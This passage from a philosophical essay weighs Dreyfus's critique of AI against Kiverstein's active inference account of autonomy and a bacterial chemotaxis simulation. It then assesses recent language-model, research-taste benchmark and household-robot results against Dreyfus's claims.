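The paper's main example of adaptive active inference is Tschantz and colleagues' simulation of chemotaxis, the way bacteria such as *E. coli* find food by following chemical gradients. A bacterium "runs" straight ahead while conditions improve and otherwise "tumbles" into a new direction. At each step, the simulated agent observed whether it was facing up or down the gradient, then either ran forward one unit or tumbled into a random direction. It started with random estimates of how each action would change the gradient and had to learn better ones. The designers made facing up the gradient its preferred observation, and the agent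 looked only one step ahead.

Tschantz and his co-authors compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. Agents minimised expected free energy, pursued only the preferred observation, sought only information, or acted at random. The researchers trained 300 models for each combination of strategy and training length. They then placed each agent 400 units from the chemical source and gave it 1,000 steps to approach, with no further learning. Every agent chose its actions in this test by minimising expected free energy, so any difference between agents came from what they had learned.

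Agents trained with expected free energy learned to reach the area around the source in the fewest steps. Those that had sought only information or acted at random also improved with training, but the purely goal-directed ones hardly did. After 4,000 steps of training, 36 percent of the goal-directed agents still failed to get even 50 units closer to the source, while every agent trained in the other three ways succeeded. In one failure the researchers examined, the agent's model wrongly predicted that tumbling was the better way to stay pointed up the gradient, so the agent kept tumbling and never ran often enough to correct the mistake. When they gave a similarly faulty model to an agent that also sought information, it tumbled for about 900 steps, until there was little left to learn from tumbling, then tried running and discovered the error.

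The simulation shows that valuing information can help an agent recover from a bad start, but the task was easy enough that random exploration could do the same. *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can also produce this kind of search, with agents moving actively for longer when heading towards the target. Success at chemotaxis is therefore weak evidence for active inference in particular.

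The simulation is weaker still as evidence for sensorimotor autonomy, although Kiverstein and colleagues present it as a proof of concept for modelling such autonomy. The agent has no habits that sustain one another, and it loses nothing if it stops running or tumbling. They suggest that the agent uses changes in free energy as feedback on how well it is doing, much as an animal might feel better or worse. But the published algorithm only compares the expected free energy of the two actions and has no separate feedback signal.

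The paper sketches autonomy itself informally, using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of states that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside, so once the blanket's states are known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. Each process in an agent would have its own blanket, and one process would enable another by keeping the other's sensory states within the range it needs. The authors leave it to future research to turn this sketch into a working model.

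### The list of possible actions

Tschantz and his co-authors chose the simulated agent's two actions and two observations. Kiverstein and colleagues, crediting a reviewer, raise the problem that a real agent could do indefinitely many things, so it has to narrow them down before it can compare their expected free energy. They admit that most active inference models have avoided the question by specifying the options in advance, which is what Dreyfus had objected to in Pengi.

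They answer with the hypothesis that an agent with sensorimotor autonomy will not usually face a problem so open that it must first work out what the problem is, because its habits and skills will already have made some actions stand out. They accept that such problems will sometimes arise and suggest that the agent could then explore. In a note, they leave open whether the relevance problem would return when the agent had to decide where to explore.

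The hypothesis is plausible for familiar situations, and it improves on Dreyfus's use of Freeman's rabbits. Hunger can make a rabbit more responsive to food, but people also acquire concerns, such as keeping a workshop tidy, and habits could make them responsive to what matters for those. Situations for which the agent has no habit, or has two that conflict, are more difficult, and an agent that can only run or tumble can't be used to test them. A better test would use a robot that had formed its own habits and then faced an interruption that none of them fitted.

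### Systems that forget their history

The paper adopts Di Paolo's idea of robots with habits, but Di Paolo rejects the paper's mathematics. He and his colleagues argue that enactive theory conflicts with the free energy principle as it stood in 2022. The principle assumes that a system settles into a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in any given condition no longer changes. After a disturbance, such a system eventually returns to the same pattern, with no lasting trace of the disturbance. Living things keep changing what is possible for them, as when a caterpillar turns into a butterfly or a person learns to drive. Habits raise the same difficulty, since a habit exists only because of the agent's past.

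Kiverstein and colleagues agree that history is essential to adaptivity, but reply that the principle covers many kinds of system, and that a system which balances exploring with pursuing its goals will not behave like a pendulum. They expect its internal dynamics to be metastable, with patterns of coordination that keep forming and dissolving without the system settling into one. Such a system could learn in a way that depends on its past. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models that would show this.

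The chemotaxis agent does not help them here. Its past changes its estimates, but no experience could give it a third action or a new kind of observation. Di Paolo and his co-authors had also considered the suggestion that an organism moves between temporary steady states. They answered that this does not explain the transitions, which is where they think adaptive behaviour happens.

A separate objection concerns the mathematics. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined some of the simplest systems the principle might apply to, linear ones with random fluctuations and weak connections between their parts. They found that its conditions held only for a very narrow range of these systems, in which agent and environment had to influence each other symmetrically. A living agent's relation to its environment is not symmetrical.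 A lizard moves into the shade when it gets too hot, but its movement does not affect the sun. Two of the four authors, Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, had also worked on the chemotaxis simulation.

Kiverstein and colleagues answer that these conditions are idealisations, and that a real system can violate them for a while and still meet them on average over a long period. They accuse their critics of a "literalist fallacy", assuming that a system must literally have every property of a model that represents it.

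Scientists use idealised models, but they need some idea of when the resulting errors are small. Aguilera and colleagues give a simple case in which the average motion used by the principle points away from a state the system approaches, and a model that gets the direction wrong is a poor approximation. Kiverstein and his co-authors leave a related part of this criticism, about ignoring a system's history, for later work.

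Both objections cast doubt on the claim that the principle describes what makes something an agent. Kiverstein needs this claim because he wants the mathematics to represent a real property of agents. Even if the objections hold, an engineer can program an agent to minimise expected free energy, as the chemotaxis simulation shows.

### Having concerns and modelling them

Kiverstein and colleagues end their paper with an objection they do not answer. A model of autonomy may not be autonomous, just as a model of a storm is not wet. The chemotaxis agent exists only in a computer and exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings. They attribute a related argument to a 2019 paper by their co-author Froese and Shigeru Taguchi. In this argument, an organism continues to exist because of what it does, and this dependence gives it goals of its own, while a simulated agent can at most act as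 if it had such goals.

One result from Tschantz and colleagues supports this argument. They reversed some agents' preference so that they favoured facing down the gradient, and these agents learned about running away from the source. This did them no harm because the simulation contains no energy to run out of, whereas a bacterium that consistently swam away from food would starve.

The simulated agent could have concerns of its own even though designers supplied its preference. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* describes a real bacterium's basic expectations as preset by evolution and encoded in its genome, so the bacterium did not choose its goals either. But its existence depends on meeting them. The bacterium may not select among futures at all. According to *Born to act*, signals pass directly from its receptors to its motor, and the resulting movement is automatic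 and requires no desire. If so, the simulated agent plans more than the real bacterium does, although the agent's existence is not at stake.

Habits might narrow this gap. Unlike a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet, a simulated calculator really does add. If a habit is just a pattern of activity that sustains itself, a program might really have one, and a robot that moved around in the world would have a better claim to one. The dispute is then about whether losing a habit could be bad for the robot or would only change its behaviour. The paper assumes that it could be bad, by analogy with metabolism. The analogy is incomplete, because a bacterium that stops metabolising no longer exists, while a robot that loses a habit still exists and can acquire another.

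Froese and Taguchi also argue that meaning can make no difference to what an agent does in a fully deterministic simulation, so some indeterminacy is necessary. This argument is less convincing, because if the laws that govern bacteria turned out to be deterministic, it would imply that the meaning food has for bacteria makes no difference to what they do. Adding random numbers to a program also would not give it anything to care about.

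### From habits to human concerns

Dreyfus had asked for an agent with needs and a culture like ours, which is more than having something to lose. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that people care about much more than staying alive, and that many of their desires come from distinctively human ways of living. People can even set their own interests aside when they think about moral and political questions. The paper mentions, but does not discuss in detail, an enactive account of how such thinking might develop from sensorimotor habits.

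Linson and colleagues think that active inference extends to such cases. They cite a prisoner on hunger strike, who acts to bring about a future with greater social justice, and someone who dies to save another person. The formula can represent these people by giving a high probability to the outcomes they prefer, but self-maintenance does not explain why someone would starve for a cause. Their concern for justice or for another person is assumed, just as the preference for facing up the gradient was assumed in the simulation.

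Habits explain an agent's concerns better than bare survival does, since a habit can persist even when it harms the person who has it. But habits resemble cravings more than commitments. A smoker who decides to quit because she wants to see her children grow up is judging her habit by a standard that doesn't come from the habit, and she may have to disrupt much of her routine to meet it. A defender could say that her family life is also a set of habits, just a larger one. That would explain why she has both concerns, but not why she is right to think that one matters more.

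Kiverstein's proposal is therefore better suited to the significance that Dreyfus thought people share with animals. An artificial agent with self-sustaining habits might have concerns like those of Dreyfus's rabbit. It would still have to meet Dreyfus's requirements for acting intelligently in the human world, and the paper does not show how it could get from habits to meeting them.

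## What machine learning has done to the argument, 2023 to 2026

Dreyfus died in April 2017, two months before researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. These models do many things that he thought would require a humanlike body and human needs. He usually made three claims together, and how far the models undermine his argument depends on which claim is at issue. He expected that machines without such a body and needs would not respond flexibly to what is relevant in an open-ended situation. He also held that such flexibility does not come from stored rules, and that nothing matters to the machine itself.

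One of these claims can be true when another is false. A machine might behave well without caring about anything, and a machine with concerns of its own might cope with human affairs no better than a rabbit does. Kiverstein's 2022 paper was mainly about concerns, but most of the new evidence is about behaviour.

### How a transformer weighs context

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) describes training as producing a statistical model of how tokens relate to one another, which the system uses to extend whatever text it receives. To do this well, the system has to take account of how words affect each other. "Bank", for example, means something different after "river" than after "savings".

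Transformers do this with a calculation called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what the token needs from other tokens, the key describes what a token has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. The formula is:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. *QK*ᵀ gives a score for each pair of tokens, which is high when the query of one matches the key of the other. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives weights that add up to 1.

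Take the phrase "the river bank", with one token per word and *d* = 4, so that √*d* = 2. To keep the example small, let each value be a single number, positive for water and negative for money. With invented scores, the calculation for "bank" is:

| Word | Score | Score ÷ 2 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 |
| river | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 1 |
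| bank | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 |

Multiplying each weight by its value and adding the results gives 0.67, so the model now treats "bank" as having to do with water. If "savings" replaces "river", with the same score and a value of −1, the result is −0.67. A real model makes many such calculations in parallel in each of its many layers, so later layers compare words whose numbers already reflect the words around them. Training sets the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values.

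### Whether the regress still applies

Minsky's program needed a further frame to determine which frame applied. With attention, the model compares the tokens directly, without a further rule for when the comparison applies, and no programmer decides in advance which cues matter in which situation. Dreyfus's regress therefore does not start. This is consistent with his argument, which he aimed at systems that must first classify their situation.

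Attention avoids the regress in a way that fits Dreyfus's view less well. He thought people cope because they never consider most of what is irrelevant. A standard transformer compares all the tokens in a text with one another and gives most of them little weight. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that means up to a million scores in each calculation. Papert's complaint that Dreyfus never asked what a vastly larger computer could do looks stronger now than it did in 1968.

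Attention also covers only the model's current input. An agent repairing a large program must choose which of several thousand files to open before it can weigh their contents. It can use file names and search results to choose, so again there is no regress, but it may miss a file that nothing in its input points to. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, calls the surrounding text "co-text" and distinguishes it from the wider context of human language use. He thinks co-text makes up for missing context remarkably well, because its patterns come from people's use of language.

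The Dreyfus brothers' worry about generalisation remains. A network can learn to weigh the wrong things, and only tests can show whether it has.

Language models succeed without anyone writing rules about rivers and banks into them, which supports Dreyfus's view that flexible behaviour does not require such rules. It is harder to say what training produces inside the model. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls. The first looks up past observations in a table and gets 83 percent of a test right. The second calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76 percent right. The first scores higher, although only the second contains anything like a law of falling. Researchers have found structures inside real networks that mirror some part of the world. If these structures guide what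 a model does, they are representations, and a machine can behave flexibly while using them. This would not settle whether human coping also involves representations.

In *Framing the Predictive Mind*, Reynolds (2024) applies Dreyfus's argument to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and works to reduce its errors. His criticism includes enactive versions of active inference, the approach Kiverstein used in 2022. He argues that the frame problem is in some ways worse for predictive processing than for AI, because the theory aims to explain all cognition with a few components and allows no mechanism outside them. He thinks its defenders have not shown that these components can account for how people establish what is relevant and switch between contexts.

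Language models weaken one reason for this doubt, since they are first trained to predict the next token and can switch subjects within a conversation. They also show that a fixed list of basic actions need not be a narrow limit, because a model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary but can combine tokens into any number of plans. However, a model learns from far more text than any person could read, so its success does not show that a brain could manage with the components that predictive processing allows, which is what Reynolds asks.

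### Software with unstated requirements

Many tests of programming agents spell out what the agent has to do. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives an example from another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster version of part of a software library. The instructions list features the agent can leave out and state how much faster the result must be. Such a task is rather like a micro-world, because the person who wrote it has already decided what matters.

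Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, designed the FrontierCode benchmark to include requirements that users leave unstated. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote criteria for whether they would accept an agent's changes. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails one of them scores zero. A user might report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a parallel part. An agent that repairs only the reported bug has followed its instructions but missed something a good programmer would look for.

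In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent and Grok 4.7 28.6 percent. Cognition has found with Devin that models have trouble inferring what users intend and respecting unstated constraints. This is a practical form of the relevance problem, but the scores do not isolate it, since an agent can also fail because the code is difficult. Even so, Dreyfus's argument gives little reason to expect a machine without a body or needs to score above 40 percent.

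### Expert judgement in research

Dreyfus's experts see what to do without working through rules. Researchers use "taste" for a similar sense of which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn 2026) tested part of this ability on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem.

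Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

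Each problem came with a rule for scoring attempts. Dreyfus had objected that human life provides no such rule, so Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the experts could see their scores. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the missing score.

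In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) obtained a less favourable result when they asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these researchers' choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Almost all the models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

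The gap is imprecise because each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader also objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had done little reasoning and could not search the web.

In TasteVal, a model that chooses a bad experiment sees the result and can try another. TASTE requires a model to judge before anyone has run an experiment, and compares its judgment with what experienced researchers prefer. The Dreyfus brothers expected that a network unlike people would not share people's sense of what is similar and appropriate. The TASTE result is some evidence for this, but it does not show that the researchers' preferences are correct. TasteVal shows that a model can outperform experts without sharing their background, at least when it can use results to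 correct its choices.

### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Dreyfus thought that people learn to cope with rooms by crawling and walking around many of them. In September 2026, Brett Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the robotics company Figure, announced a test of a humanoid robot in 30 rented homes that it had never entered. The robot, which used a neural network called Helix 2.5, had to tidy toys, make a bed and fold towels. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技, tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure.

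The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A network that had the same training in the three chores, but had not first been trained on a large collection of data about human behaviour, succeeded in 9 percent. This supports Dreyfus's idea that particular skills depend on a broad familiarity with the world. It also suggests that a machine can acquire some of this familiarity from data about people, without growing up as a person. But Figure chose the chores, and the robot had practised them elsewhere. The test does not show whether the robot would notice that a towel was wet and hang it up instead.

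In November, Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reported that HALO, a system Apple had trained in 1,000 virtual homes, succeeded 91 percent of the time in real interiors the robot had not encountered before. The two figures come from separate tests, so they do not show which robot is better.

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Apple in which Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, controlled a robot arm using cameras and code, with no demonstrations of the tasks. In a laboratory, it succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts at 12 tasks, while two networks trained specially for robot control succeeded in 49 and 30. When the instruction was to put all the tools except the hammer in a bin, Claude succeeded nine times out of nine, and the specialised networks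 succeeded twice and three times respectively. The set-up may explain part of the overall difference, because Claude could recover after a collision stopped the arm, whereas such a stop ended the attempt for the other networks.

The general model also got around obstacles in ways nobody had programmed. When the gripper could not pick up a book lying flat on a table, the model pushed the book to the edge to expose a side the gripper could grasp.

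Dreyfus thought that fluent coping comes first and that people deliberate when something goes wrong. The Apple system deliberates throughout. Its successful attempts took an average of 280 seconds, including 211 seconds of reasoning. The specialised networks were much faster when they succeeded, but they often picked up the wrong object. The more deliberate system was therefore more sensitive to what mattered, the opposite of what Dreyfus's account of expertise would suggest. A simulation result is closer to his view, since replacing the camera images with written descriptions cut the general model's success rate from 82.8 to 36.8 percent.

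Dreyfus had complained that experience never changed what Brooks's robots treated as significant. Bagherieh and colleagues left their system's underlying model unchanged but gave the system a memory in which it kept notes on its successes and failures. After practising a set of two-armed tasks, it used these notes to succeed in 84.1 percent of attempts with new arrangements of objects, up from 26.4 percent before practising.

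### Whether anything matters to a language model

None of these results shows that a machine cares whether it succeeds. But enactive theorists had held that competent language depends on caring, because it requires sense-making, a living being's activity of relating to the world in terms of what is good or bad for it. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that they must now accept either that language models make sense of things without a living body or that competent language does not require sense-making.

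The paper accepts that language models make sense of things in a new, non-biological way. It argues that they have overcome the problem of commonsense knowledge in practice, which makes it harder to call them mindless. It also argues that separating competence from sense-making would create a problem for enactive theorists, who want to say that human thinking is closely connected to lived experience.

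Durt's account of co-text offers a way to avoid this problem. A model's fluency may depend on sense-making done by the people who wrote its training texts. People could then need lived experience to learn a language, even though a machine can learn one from their writing. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, similarly treats language models as a medium of human action, not as separate objects. The co-text explanation is less convincing for TasteVal, where a model outperformed experts on problems whose solutions nobody had published. But skill at such problems does not show that anything is good or bad for the model.

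Birhane and McGann reject the comparison with human speakers. They argue that claims about the linguistic abilities of these models assume that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture everything essential about it. On their enactive view, language is something people do together. Two people at a job interview, for example, are taking part in a shared activity before either speaks, and each remark eases one tension between them and creates others. They think even the simplest linguistic exchange requires bodies, participation and something at risk, so playing with a baby who cannot yet talk is closer to such an exchange than producing grammatical sentences is.

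Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, replied that he knows of nobody who claims language models capture a language or its data completely. He has a point, because a model can be very capable without capturing everything. But his reply does not affect the argument about risk, which would hold even if the training data were complete. Birhane and McGann deny only that current models can be linguistic agents in the way humans are, which leaves room for the different kind of sense-making that *Sense-Making Reconsidered* proposes.

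Kiverstein does not appear to have published anything on language models. Froese, his co-author in 2022, wrote *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* with Durt and Fuchs. The paper argues against attributing understanding to language models.

The criteria in the 2022 paper give little support to the idea that a language model has concerns, because they apply only to a system that has to keep itself going. A language model's stored numbers stay the same whether its answer is good or bad. A company may withdraw a model that performs poorly, but that does not make performance matter to the model, any more than it would for a kettle. An agent that keeps notes, like Apple's, comes somewhat closer to having habits, because its past affects what it does next. Losing the notes would make it worse at its tasks, but it does not have to do them well to keep running.
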